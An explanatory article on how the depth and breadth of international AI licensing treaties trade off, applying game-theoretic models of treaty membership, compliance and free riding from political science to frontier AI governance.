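# Breadth and depth in the design of AI licensing treaties

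## What an AI licensing treaty is, and what depth and breadth mean

An AI licensing treaty is an agreement under which each member state forbids the development or release of certain AI systems unless the developer holds a government licence. Proposals for such treaties usually concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines frontier systems as highly capable, general-purpose systems that could threaten global security.

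No AI licensing treaty exists yet. The only binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, covers AI in general. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the twenty jurisdictions had negotiated or signed it without taking on any duty aimed at general-purpose models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed more ambitious agreements drafted by researchers. People who favour an international agreement over national laws alone point out that AI chips pass through a global supply chain, so checking compliance requires several countries. They add that harm from AI crosses borders and that competing states may neglect safety.

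AI licensing treaties can differ in depth and breadth. Political scientists use "depth" to mean how much a treaty requires of its members and "breadth" to mean how many members it has.

### From treaty to licence

An AI licensing treaty requires each member state to create a licensing system in its national law. Each country's legislature passes a statute that makes it an offence to train a covered model without a licence and gives a regulator the power to grant or refuse one. A developer applies to the regulator with the evidence the statute requires. If the regulator refuses and the developer trains the model anyway, the developer has broken the national statute but not the treaty, because it is not a party to the treaty. The state breaks the treaty if it lets the training go ahead.

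Draft agreements follow this pattern. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full agreement to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human ability. Each party would promise to "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to train models above set limits. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an international organisation that would certify states and leave governments to regulate their own firms. It would check whether a country's rules meet the common standard and whether the country enforces them. Civil aviation works in much the same way. A UN agency sets minimum standards for pilots' licences, and national authorities issue the licences.

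Joining a treaty usually takes more than a signature. A signature subject to ratification does not yet commit the state to the treaty's duties, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps the official papers of several nuclear treaties. The signature shows that the state is willing to continue the process, and it obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state consents to the duties later, by ratifying the treaty. The interval gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, which for a licensing treaty means the licensing statute. A state that never signed can sometimes join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

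Many treaties take effect only once enough states have ratified them. Article 2 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on the general rules for treaties, therefore reserves the word "party" for a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. The distinction matters for any claim about membership, because a state that has signed a licensing treaty may have no licensing law, no regulator, and little prospect of getting either through its parliament.

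### Depth

The usual definition of depth comes from a debate about compliance. In the early 1990s, a group of scholars observed that states mostly keep their treaties, even though those that don't face little punishment, and concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, suspected that states complied because the treaties were easy to keep. They compared this reliance on compliance rates to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes, when an orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals can keep the number down by playing simpler pieces.

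So they needed a measure of difficulty. Ideally, they wrote, depth would be the share of the possible benefits of perfect cooperation that a treaty captures. Because those benefits are hard to identify in practice, they instead defined depth as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. This definition covers what the text requires, not whether states comply.

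Let *t* be the strictness that a treaty requires and *b* the strictness that a given state would have chosen anyway. The treaty's depth for that state is *t* − *b*, or zero if *b* is at least as large as *t*. Because *b* differs from state to state, the same treaty can be deep for one state and shallow for another.

EU law puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations that go into training a model). A treaty that only repeated those duties would have no depth for France. For a country without an AI law, the same treaty would mean a new statute, a new regulator and new costs for its companies. A country's own rules can also change. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation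 would have made a treaty requiring such reports deeper for the United States, even though the treaty's text stayed the same.

Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggested using either the situation when states signed or the trend in the years before as a baseline, and admitted that both are crude. Their arms-control cases show how much the choice matters. SALT II, the 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, required significant cuts in launchers and bombers. But it also allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40 per cent by 1985. The total number of nuclear weapons, including cruise missiles, could rise by 50 to 70 per cent, much as both sides had been planning. Measured against those plans, the treaty was shallow. START, signed in 1991, cut the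 warheads it covered by about 40 per cent. It looks deep against either baseline, but both are based on the conduct of a Soviet state that soon ceased to exist.

AI will probably make the baseline even harder to determine. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects governments to change their minds about the risks and benefits of AI faster than they do in other fields. If so, an estimate of a licensing treaty's depth would need to include a date.

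### Five components of depth

A licensing treaty can affect a state in several ways, and a single measure of depth would not show which of them a government objects to. The table therefore splits depth into five components. The minimum licensing criteria in the second row are the conditions that every party must require a developer to meet before granting it a licence.

| Component | A weak version | A strong version |
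|---|---|---|
| Which systems need a licence | Only the largest civilian training runs | Medium-sized runs too, including military ones |
| How strict the minimum licensing criteria are | The developer tests its own model and files the results | The developer must give positive evidence of safety and pass outside audits |
| Who decides on a licence | The national regulator alone | Foreign inspectors, each with the power to refuse |
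| What outsiders may inspect | A yearly report from the government | Training code, data and computing sites, at short notice |
| What follows a breach | Talks among the parties | Trade bans and other sanctions |

Most proposals use the amount of training computation to decide which systems a treaty covers. Regulators can estimate that before training, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities that early. The thresholds in Scholefield and colleagues' review run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Scher and colleagues would require approval for training above 10²² FLOP and prohibit it above 10²⁴. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so developers had already exceeded their proposed limit.

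A fixed computation threshold also becomes less strict over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. On that estimate, a developer could match a 10²⁴ FLOP model two years later with about a ninth of the computation, well under the threshold. Many proposals therefore provide for regular revision, so a state cannot know, when it ratifies, how deep the treaty will become.

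Licensing criteria can require evidence that a model is dangerous or evidence that it is safe. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Luca Righetti, who wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to stop, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to show that it is safe. The two standards are far apart because the tests are immature. The UK's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe, so a treaty that strictly required proof of safety would have prevented regulators from licensing anyone, in effect banning development. Miotti and Wasil acknowledge this difficulty and rely on broader risk assessments instead.

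Under Trager and colleagues' plan, the international body judges each country, whose own regulator judges its developers. Scher and colleagues would go much further, requiring inspectors from both the United States and China to be on site and approve in writing any run above their lower threshold. For most governments, that would be a large transfer of authority. Finke considers a milder arrangement, in which a council of experts decides when to relax the treaty's limits, but expects even this to make states less willing to join, since they might later disagree with the council about the risks.

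**Inspection.** Outsiders can learn much from customs records, financial data and satellite images of data centres without entering a building. Scholefield and colleagues rank these methods as more feasible than on-site inspections. The Scher draft relies on both. Developers would have to give international staff supervised access to all training code and data, and any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. That risk may be a greater burden than the licence for a state whose companies lead the field.

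Finke assumes, as the pessimistic case, that a state that breaches the treaty suffers mainly a loss of reputation. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, proposes commercial penalties. Certified states would refuse imports containing AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states specialised chips.

Downs and colleagues give a reason to think that this last component cannot stay weak while the others grow strong. In their model of two countries cutting tariffs, each gains by cheating while the other complies, and as the cuts deepen, that temptation grows faster than the benefit of the deal. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures are specific to their example and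 don't apply to AI, but the relationship should hold wherever a state would gain from breaking the rules while others keep them.

The components also affect states differently. A country with many data centres but no frontier developer may care little about the licensing criteria and a great deal about inspections.

### Breadth

Breadth is the extent to which the relevant states accept the treaty's duties. It needs two measures, the number of states that accept them and those states' share of frontier AI development, because the two can differ widely. Suppose that, in a world of 200 states, 150 ratify one licensing treaty, and those 150 host 4 per cent of the computing power that developers use for frontier AI. A rival treaty has three parties, which host 92 per cent. The first treaty covers three quarters of the world's states and the second almost none, yet the second is 23 times as broad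 when measured by share of computing power.

Writers on AI agreements tend to measure breadth by the members' share of AI activity. Finke assumes a treaty among the NATO members and China, with some weaker AI states outside. Scholefield and colleagues argue that an effective treaty must include the United States and China. Share is a better guide than the number of members to how much current activity the licences would cover, but it depends on which activity is measured. Taiwan, for example, has a small part in frontier models but makes most of the world's AI chips. Its diplomatic position also makes ordinary membership difficult, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement's principles, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

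Counting states is still useful, partly because shares can change quickly. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months, so a state with the money and the chips might not stay marginal for long. A deeper disagreement concerns the risk itself. If harm rises roughly in proportion to the amount of unlicensed development, covering 92 per cent of that development prevents most of the harm. Scher and colleagues believe that one superintelligent system built anywhere could be fatal to everyone, and on that view the other 8 per cent could make the whole treaty fail.

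A treaty can be broad on either measure and still have little effect. If the three parties in the example all had equivalent licensing laws before they signed, their treaty covers nearly all frontier development but changes nothing. If most of the 150 have no frontier developers, ratification requires only that they pass a statute under which nobody will apply for a license.

Designers of a licensing treaty must decide which requirements, accepted by which states, would most change how developers build frontier AI. Stricter requirements help only if the states that matter stay in the treaty, and some of them may prefer to leave or never join. Political scientists disagree about whether greater depth must reduce breadth, and much of the disagreement depends on whether every party must accept the same duties.

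## Why more demanding treaties can lose members

A government that dislikes a treaty's terms can stay out. Political scientists and economists have described three ways in which stricter terms can reduce membership. A single standard may suit only the most willing states. Deep commitments need heavy penalties, which some governments won't accept. And a state can often benefit from other states' restraint without joining. None of these models concerns AI, so applying them to licensing is inference.

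### A single standard for every member

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1998 that treaties with few founding members tend to become deeper than treaties with many. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with eleven states that pollute the same body of water. State 1 wants the lowest pollution limit, state 2 the next lowest, and so on up to state 11. The states choose one limit for everybody by majority vote.

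If all eleven states vote, they settle on the limit that state 6 prefers. State 6 and the five laxer states would vote down any lower limit, and state 6 and the five keener states would vote down any higher one. Either group of six is a majority. If only states 1 to 5 form the treaty, state 3's preferred limit wins for the same reason, because state 3 is now in the middle. The smaller treaty is stricter because states 6 to 11, which prefer looser limits, have no vote.

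A treaty with a stricter limit can reduce pollution less if fewer states join. Suppose that, without a treaty, state 1 would release one unit, state 2 two units, and so on up to state 11, for a total of 66. The eleven-state treaty sets the limit at six units, so states 7 to 11 must cut 15 units between them. The five-state treaty sets the limit at three units, so states 4 and 5 must cut three units between them. Both figures assume that members already below the limit don't pollute more than before. As Gilligan points out, the treaty would let them pollute up to the limit. If they all did, the total would return to 66 under either treaty.

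The example also leaves out an outvoted state's right to refuse to sign. A district outvoted in a national parliament has no such right and must still obey the law. If states 7 to 11 all refused, the remaining six would settle on a limit between those that states 3 and 4 prefer. States 5 and 6 would then have a reason to leave too.

Gilligan says people often make this argument about the European Community. It had only six founding members, partly because other western European governments were unwilling to integrate their economies as far. Including them would presumably have required a weaker founding treaty.

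A licensing treaty with one set of minimum criteria could face the same choice. Suppose five governments want to require developers to give positive evidence of safety, and six will accept only a rule that developers test their own models. A majority vote among all eleven would produce the weaker rule. The five could adopt the stricter rule among themselves, but developers in the other six countries would need no licence.

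Unlike the pollution example, a licensing treaty with minimum criteria sets only a floor, so a state that wants stricter rules could keep them at home. Its developers would still bear costs that their foreign competitors avoided. The whole argument also depends on the assumption that every member must set its policy at the same level. Gilligan's model drops that assumption, and the tradeoff between breadth and depth disappears.

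### Deeper commitments need heavier penalties

Even if every state accepts the same standard, each may be tempted to break it. In the model of Downs and colleagues, this temptation limits tariff cuts to about 37 per cent. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them by the same percentage. If one breaks the agreement, the other puts its tariff back up for a certain number of periods.

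The temptation to cheat grows faster than the gains from the treaty because each country starts with its tariff at the level that suits it best. A small cut from that level does little harm, just as a step away from the top of a rounded hill loses little height, but each further cut does more. The loss from a country's own tariff cut therefore grows roughly with the square of the cut, so doubling the cut quadruples the loss. The benefit from the other country's cut grows roughly in proportion to that cut. A country that cheats keeps the benefit and avoids the loss, so its reward for cheating also grows with the square.

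Let *D* be the extra amount that a country gets by cheating for one period, and *G* the amount that it gains in each period when both comply. If it cheats, it loses *G* in each of the *T* periods of punishment that follow. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the value it puts today on one unit of gain in the next period. The country complies if

*D* ≤ *G* × (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵀ)

Downs and colleagues set *δ* at 0.95. The sum in brackets is about 1.85 for two periods of punishment, and it never exceeds 19, however long the punishment lasts. If cheating is worth more than 19 times the gain from a period of cooperation, no threat of this kind can deter it.

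This affects membership because governments expect that they will sometimes want to break the rules. Downs and colleagues describe political leaders who know that an industry will sometimes press them hard for protection, and who therefore want penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to allow an occasional breach. A government in that position has a reason to avoid a treaty with severe penalties. One answer is to admit only states that will seldom need to break the rules, and to set a deeper standard for them. Downs and colleagues thought this might explain why many deep treaties have few members, but they said they did not know whether states must choose between solving a problem aggressively and building a broad community.

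The history of trade rules supports the claim that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty of 1947, either side in a dispute could block a ruling, and members used formal sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members must accept a ruling unless all of them vote to reject it. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without this protection against cheating. However, this history is not evidence that enforcement drives members away.

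The model implies that penalties in a licensing treaty should match what a state gains from a breach. If the treaty only obliges developers to file test results, a state gains little by letting them not file. If it forbids training runs above a certain size, a state that breaks it could let its companies take the lead while their rivals wait. Only severe penalties would deter that, and the states with the most ambitious developers would have the most reason to reject those penalties.

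Retaliation may also work less well in AI than in trade. A country that cheats on tariffs can later lose what it gained, because trade continues. If a few months of unlicensed training gave a state a lasting advantage, the threat of later punishment would deter it less.

### Free riding

Penalties for members do nothing about states that never join. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked what treaties can achieve when no outside authority can make states join or comply. In such a world, every member must satisfy the participation constraint:

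*U*(inside) ≥ *U*(outside)

The left side is what the state expects to get as a member, and the right side is what it expects to get if it stays out and the other members go ahead. A state can prefer the treaty to no treaty and still fail this test if it would rather let the others do the work.

Barrett (1995), in *The economics of international agreements*, explained the model in a report for the FAO, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The simplest version makes strong assumptions:

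- All countries are identical.
- Each unit of pollution that any country prevents is worth the same amount, *w*, to every country.
- A country that prevents *q* units pays *cq*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last.
- Outsiders consider only their own benefit, and each prevents *w*/*c* units.
- Members consider the benefit to all *k* members, and each prevents *k* times as much.
- If a member leaves, the others reduce their efforts to suit the smaller group. They have no other way to punish it.

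Barrett worked out the results for ten countries, with *w* at 10 and *c* at 0.25.

| Number of members | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

With two members in place, a third country gets 4,600 whether it joins or stays out, and Barrett assumes that it joins. A fourth country would get 5,600 as a member but 6,200 as an outsider, so it stays out and the treaty ends up with three members. Every country would do far better if all ten joined, but any one of them could then raise its own benefit from 20,000 to 32,600 by leaving. The three-member treaty raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, which is about 12 per cent of the possible gain, since full cooperation would have produced 200,000.

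A little algebra shows where the number three comes from. When a country joins as member number *k*, total prevention rises by 2(*k* − 1)*w*/*c*. Half of the increase comes from the new member and half from the existing members, which do more because they now have one more country's benefit to consider. The increase is worth 2(*k* − 1)*w*²/*c* to the new member, while its own costs rise by (*k*² − 1)*w*²/2*c*. It joins only if the benefit is at least as large as the cost:

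2(*k* − 1) ≥ (*k*² − 1)/2

For any *k* above one, this simplifies to *k* ≤ 3. Because *w* and *c* drop out, neither a more serious problem nor a cheaper remedy would bring in a fourth member under these assumptions. As in the tariff model, the cost of a commitment grows with the square of its size, while the benefit grows only in proportion to its size.

The three-member result depends on the formulas used for costs and benefits. When Barrett tried others, the stable treaty included anywhere from no countries to all of them. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, concluded that three countries can be too many for some problems, while 200 can be a small number for others.

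Despite these changes, the more general pattern remained that many countries will sign and keep a treaty only when it adds little to what they would have done anyway. In simulations for the FAO report, Barrett modelled rich countries paying to protect biological diversity. Up to 71 countries could sustain full cooperation when it was worth only 0.02 units more than acting alone, but at most three could when it was worth about 1,823 units more. Barrett's explanation is that when many countries share a problem, one country's departure makes little difference to the rest. They have no reason to change their own policies much, so the country that leaves suffers little.

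A harsher threat, to end cooperation for ever after one breach, could in theory support larger treaties, but Barrett doubted that anyone would believe it. In Barrett's example, if countries face the same choice repeatedly, this threat can sustain full cooperation among any number of them, provided that they value next period's gains at least half as much as today's. But carrying it out would also hurt the countries that impose the punishment, and after a breach every country would gain by negotiating a fresh start. The same doubt applies to the permanent retaliation in the tariff model, so the ceiling of 37 per cent may be too high.

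If states cannot sustain a treaty that is both broad and deep, they may still do better with a shallow treaty that everyone joins than with a deeper one that few join. Barrett (2002) argued in *Consensus Treaties* that, if the model's usual assumption about rationality is relaxed slightly, countries often gain more by setting terms that everyone will accept. In the ten-country example, each country prevents 40 units of pollution without a treaty and 400 under full cooperation. If each prevented 80, their total benefit would be 72,000, compared with 57,200 from the three-member treaty. A country that dropped back to 40 units while the others carried on would gain only 200, compared with 16,200 under full cooperation, so the shallow treaty would need a much weaker deterrent.

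Barrett's work implies that a government could fully share the members' worries about frontier AI and still stay out of a licensing treaty. If licences in other countries lower the risk of a global disaster, it benefits without joining, and its own developers avoid the cost. However, the prediction that only a few states would join is less discouraging for AI than for pollution. In the ten-country example, three members make up three tenths of the polluting countries. A treaty among a few states with most of the world's advanced chips and leading developers could cover a much larger share of frontier AI. Each member's departure would also matter more to the others, so they would respond more strongly than the model allows.

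### Why a leading state may prefer a small group

Real states differ in size, and the largest often shape the terms. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) models one leading state that decides how much effort to demand and which states to invite. Every member must make the same effort and bears the same burden in doing so, but a large state's effort contributes more to the common good than a small state's.

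A small state therefore has the weakest reason to join. It takes on as great a burden as a large one, but its contribution barely changes the result, even for itself. As the leader demands more, the smallest members drop out first.

Stone and colleagues then simulated thousands of worlds and varied the leader's size. In worlds with many small states, making the leader larger raised its average demand from 1.80 to 2.86 on the model's scale of effort and shrank its coalition from 44 to 32 per cent of the other states' combined size. In worlds with fewer states of more varied sizes, the demand rose from 5.04 to 7.40 and the coalition shrank from about 62 to 54 per cent.

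A larger leader gains more from each increase in effort, so it is willing to lose some small partners in return for more effort from the others. It also finds it harder to threaten small states, because the main punishment in the model is to stop cooperating for a time, and a large leader would lose so much by stopping that they don't expect it to. Stone and colleagues give foreign aid as an example. In the early Cold War, the United States provided aid almost alone. It could credibly make its own contributions depend on its allies' contributions only after their economies had grown.

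Even in this model, the tradeoff does not always hold. In one of three worked examples, the leader could demand more each time the coalition grew, because that example had no very small states. Stone and colleagues also acknowledge that every state would join if the leader could set a separate quota for each one. They excluded that possibility, partly because they considered universal participation unrealistic. Their result, like the voting example, depends on limits on how much duties can vary between members.

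Applied to AI, the model suggests that the United States might prefer a strict licensing treaty with a few important partners to a weak one with a hundred members. Countries without any AI industry could accept strict rules with little difficulty, so the strict treaty would probably lose countries with a few modest developers instead. Those countries would need a capable regulator and perhaps foreign inspectors to control a small part of the world's risk.

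Stone and colleagues also considered an institution that lets members detect and answer a breach in half the time. Cheaters then benefited for a shorter time, so the leader could demand more effort and also keep smaller states in the coalition. An inspection system might therefore attract some states that expect others to cheat, while putting off states with secrets to protect.

### Like-minded members and high compliance

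Under each of these mechanisms, a treaty's members tend to be the states that can most easily comply with it. Researchers call this selection, and it makes a treaty's compliance record hard to interpret. Suppose twenty states join a licensing treaty and all of them comply. If eighteen already had equivalent laws and would have kept them, the treaty changed policy in at most two. Comparing members with outsiders would not solve the problem, since the two groups probably differed before the treaty existed.

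*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) raised this problem about earlier research on a clause of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. States might comply because they have made a legal commitment, or because of the same conditions that led them to sign. A reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), accepts that selection is a real problem but disputes von Stein's statistical method. It argues that a treaty can attract willing states and also hold them to their promises later. In the case of licensing, a government that already licenses its developers may want to stop after an election, and a treaty could make that harder. The treaty's depth for that state would be zero at signature and greater afterwards.

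Downs and colleagues criticised the managerial school, whose scholars see most breaches as problems for the parties to manage together. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) treated states' willingness to comply as a working assumption and did not rely on a high compliance rate, which they thought nobody could measure. They argued that governments rarely decide to break a treaty after weighing up the benefits. More often, the treaty is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to carry it out, or the required changes take time.

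Ambiguous treaty terms leave room for honest disagreement and for clever ways around the rules. For example, GATT prohibited import quotas, but when American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competition, US trade lawyers arranged for Japanese companies to limit their own sales "voluntarily". The United States imposed no official quota, so it was debatable whether it had broken the treaty. An AI licensing treaty would invite similar disputes. If it required a licence for any training run above a certain size, a developer might split the work into smaller runs and argue that none of them needed one.

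The argument about capacity applies even more directly to licensing. Chayes and Chayes distinguish treaties that restrain governments from treaties meant to change what private companies do. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to control companies it needs laws, detailed regulations, technical staff and money, and it may still fail. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help. Rich countries have failed too, as inspectors in Iraq found when they learned that its nuclear weapons programme had obtained supplies from companies in the United States and West Germany, despite export controls in both countries.

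On this view, a demanding licensing treaty would often fail because regulators could not carry it out. Clear definitions, training, money and time to prepare would help more than sanctions, and would make strict duties easier for weaker states to accept. Chayes and Chayes also expect states to consider these difficulties before they sign. Important parties that doubt they or others can comply may agree only to looser terms.

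Downs and colleagues replied with a case that managerial scholars had also used. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 they began to require separate tanks for ballast water, which empty tankers carry for stability, and compliance became almost perfect. The new rule was easier to check, which fits the managerial view. But ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues conclude that the checks worked because violators faced a penalty.

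The school that sees lack of capacity as the main problem would expect most breaches of a licensing treaty to occur in states with weak regulators. The school that thinks temptation matters more would expect them in states with competent regulators and developers close to the lead.

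## When members may take on different duties

The voting model and the leading-state model both give every member the same duty, which Gilligan calls the identical-policy assumption. Without it, the tradeoff between breadth and depth can disappear, because a reluctant state can join on easier terms without loosening anyone else's. Suppose three states pollute the same lake and two are keen to clean it up. The third wants a loose limit for itself and strict limits for its neighbours, so letting the other two pollute more would not please it.

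Some policies have to be identical for all members. Countries that share a currency have a single money supply, and when European governments planned theirs, they discussed letting a "hard core" of states go first. Other treaties let members' duties differ. Under the Montreal Protocol, the United States, Japan and Canada had different levels of ozone-depleting chemicals. The designers of a licensing treaty would have to decide which duties must be identical and which may differ.

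### How Gilligan's model works

Each state in the model chooses how much to pollute. State *i* would like to emit *zᵢ* units itself and would like everyone else to emit nothing. If it actually emits *xᵢ*, its loss is

(*xᵢ* − *zᵢ*)² + the sum of *xⱼ*² over all other states *j*

The first term is what a state loses by departing from its preferred emissions level, and the second is the harm it suffers from other states' emissions. As in the tariff model, a state loses little from its first small cut. The harm term is squared too, so a heavy polluter does disproportionate harm. Without a treaty, every state emits its preferred amount.

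A randomly chosen state then proposes a treaty. The proposal lists the states to invite and sets an emissions limit for each, while states not on the list may emit as much as they like. If every invited state accepts, the treaty takes effect. If any refuses, no state cuts emissions in that period, and a proposer is again chosen at random.

The proposer wants the best deal for itself, but its offer must satisfy two conditions for each of the others. Under the participation constraint, a state must do at least as well by accepting as by refusing and waiting for the next offer. Under the compliance constraint, it must do at least as well by keeping to its limit, *cᵢ*, as by cheating:

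(*zᵢ* − *cᵢ*)² ≤ *r* × the sum of (*zⱼ*² − *cⱼ*²) over all other members *j*

The left side is what the state saves in each period by ignoring its limit. The sum on the right is the extra harm it suffers in each period of punishment, when the other members go back to their preferred levels. The factor *r* is below 1 because the punishment starts one period after the cheating, and *r* rises as the punishment gets longer. Members that punish a cheater also hurt one another, because they can't aim their pollution at a single country. After a fixed number of periods, all members return to the treaty.

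### A treaty with and without the reluctant state

In Gilligan's example, states 1 to 4 each prefer to emit 1 unit, state 5 prefers to emit 2, and state 1 proposes the treaty. The table compares a treaty of all five states with one that leaves out state 5.

| | No treaty | Treaty of states 1–4 | Treaty of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution from state 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Pollution from each of states 2–4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
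| Pollution from state 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total pollution | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |
| Loss to state 1 | 7 | 4.62 | 2.06 |
| Loss to each of states 2–4 | 7 | 4.88 | 2.87 |
| Loss to state 5 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

(Gilligan prints a loss of 5.32 for states 2 to 4 in the smaller treaty. The formula gives 4.88, and the conclusion is the same either way.)

The larger treaty is better for the lake, both because state 5 pollutes less and because states 2 to 4 cut much more than they would without state 5. When state 5 reduces its pollution from 2 units to 1.34, the harm it does to each of the others falls from 4 to about 1.8. States 2 to 4 are then better off than they need to be to accept the treaty, so state 1 can ask them for larger cuts.

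State 1 could use this slack to pollute more, but it gains more by asking the others for further cuts. Each extra cut by state 2 also benefits states 3 and 4, so they are willing to cut more too. The process stops when further cuts become too costly. State 1 keeps a little of the gain, so its own limit rises from 0.47 to 0.51. Gilligan's proof that adding a member never loosens the limits therefore covers every existing member except the proposer.

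State 5 gets the easiest terms because it is the least badly off without a treaty. It cuts its pollution by a third, while states 2 to 4 cut theirs by almost nine tenths.

### What the result depends on

According to the table, state 5 would be better off outside the treaty, since it loses 0.74 as a member but would lose only 0.55 if the other four went ahead without it. It joins because, under the model's rules, once state 1 has invited it, a refusal means no treaty for anyone in that period. Gilligan acknowledges this rule as a limitation, since real treaties rarely need every relevant state to ratify before they take effect.

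If state 5 could refuse while the others went ahead, it would have good reason to expect them to do so, because a treaty of four still suits them far better than none. Different duties therefore address the problem of a single standard but not free riding. In Barrett's model, all countries are alike and every member makes the same cut, so none needs easier terms, yet only three join. Jakob, Lessmann and Wildgrube (2014) report that early climate models of this kind commonly produced small membership or low gains. *Do Abatement Quotas Lead to More Successful Climate Coalitions?* (Altamirano Cabrera, Finus and Dellink, 2008) compares treaty designs in a model with free riding and finds that uniform quotas chosen by vote are particularly good at overcoming it.

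Gilligan also assumes that states know one another's true preferences. If all five preferred 1 unit, state 5's limit would be 0.25. By convincing the others that it preferred 2, it could get a limit of 1.34, which is more than it wanted to emit. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, cite Harstad's related argument that when terms depend on preferences, countries delay revealing them to get a better deal, and that uniform treatment removes the reason to do so. Such behavior would be a serious problem in AI, where a state's baseline is so hard to establish.

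The example also doesn't show that separate limits produce a cleaner lake than a common one. By Gilligan's formula, states 1 to 4 would do best with a common limit of 0.2 and state 5 with a common limit of 0.4. Any common limit in that range would leave all five better off than no treaty, and total pollution would be between 1 and 2 units, less than the 2.18 under separate limits. The punishment for cheating would have to last long enough to deter state 5. State 5 would also lose at least 3.2, compared with 0.74 under its separate limit, so it would fight hard for special terms.

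A common limit fails when the states differ more. If state 5 preferred 3 units, even the common limit it liked best would leave it with a loss of 7.2, compared with 4 if there were no treaty. It would refuse any common limit, and the others could bring it in only on separate terms. Gilligan's argument is strongest for states this far apart.

Stone and colleagues doubt that governments often agree on separate terms for different members, because treaties nearly always divide burdens by a general rule. Members of the United Nations pay according to a formula that roughly follows the size of their economies, and fishing treaties tend to cut every fleet by the same proportion. In their model, the tradeoff between breadth and depth still holds when members differ somewhat, as long as the leading state cannot adjust every quota to suit each country.

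### The difficulty of agreeing on different duties

Schmidt and Ockenfels tested the two approaches in a laboratory in Munich for *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (2021). Groups of four people could invest in a shared project that benefited everyone, but each person earned more by leaving the investing to the others. The players differed in how much money they had and how much they gained from the project. They could negotiate before investing.

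In some groups, the players had to agree unanimously on a list of each player's contribution. In others, each player proposed a minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal became binding on all. A player with the lowest proposal could raise everyone's contribution by raising that proposal, and no one had to commit to more than they had offered. In a third set of groups, each player chose an individual commitment, much as countries set their own climate targets.

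When commitments were enforceable, investment reached 83 per cent of the best possible level under the uniform rule, 48 per cent under the tailored lists and 45 per cent under individual commitments. The tailored lists did badly because only 43 per cent of the negotiations produced an agreement, though commitments in those agreements averaged 87 per cent of the best level. When Schmidt and Ockenfels made all four players alike, the difference between the uniform rule and the lists disappeared, presumably because equal shares had become the obvious solution. Without enforcement, investment fell to 52 per cent under the uniform rule and 34 per cent under the other two.

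This is good evidence that people find it hard to agree on who should do how much. It is weaker evidence about states with sharply different interests, because every player in the experiment stood to gain from a common amount. If all four invested 75 units, even the player who gained least came out 45 ahead. No player was like a state that would prefer no treaty to any common limit. Schmidt and Ockenfels recognise that among almost 200 countries some will always be unwilling, and that a rule adopting the lowest proposal would then prevent any progress. They suggest starting with a smaller group of major countries, which gives up breadth, at least for a while.

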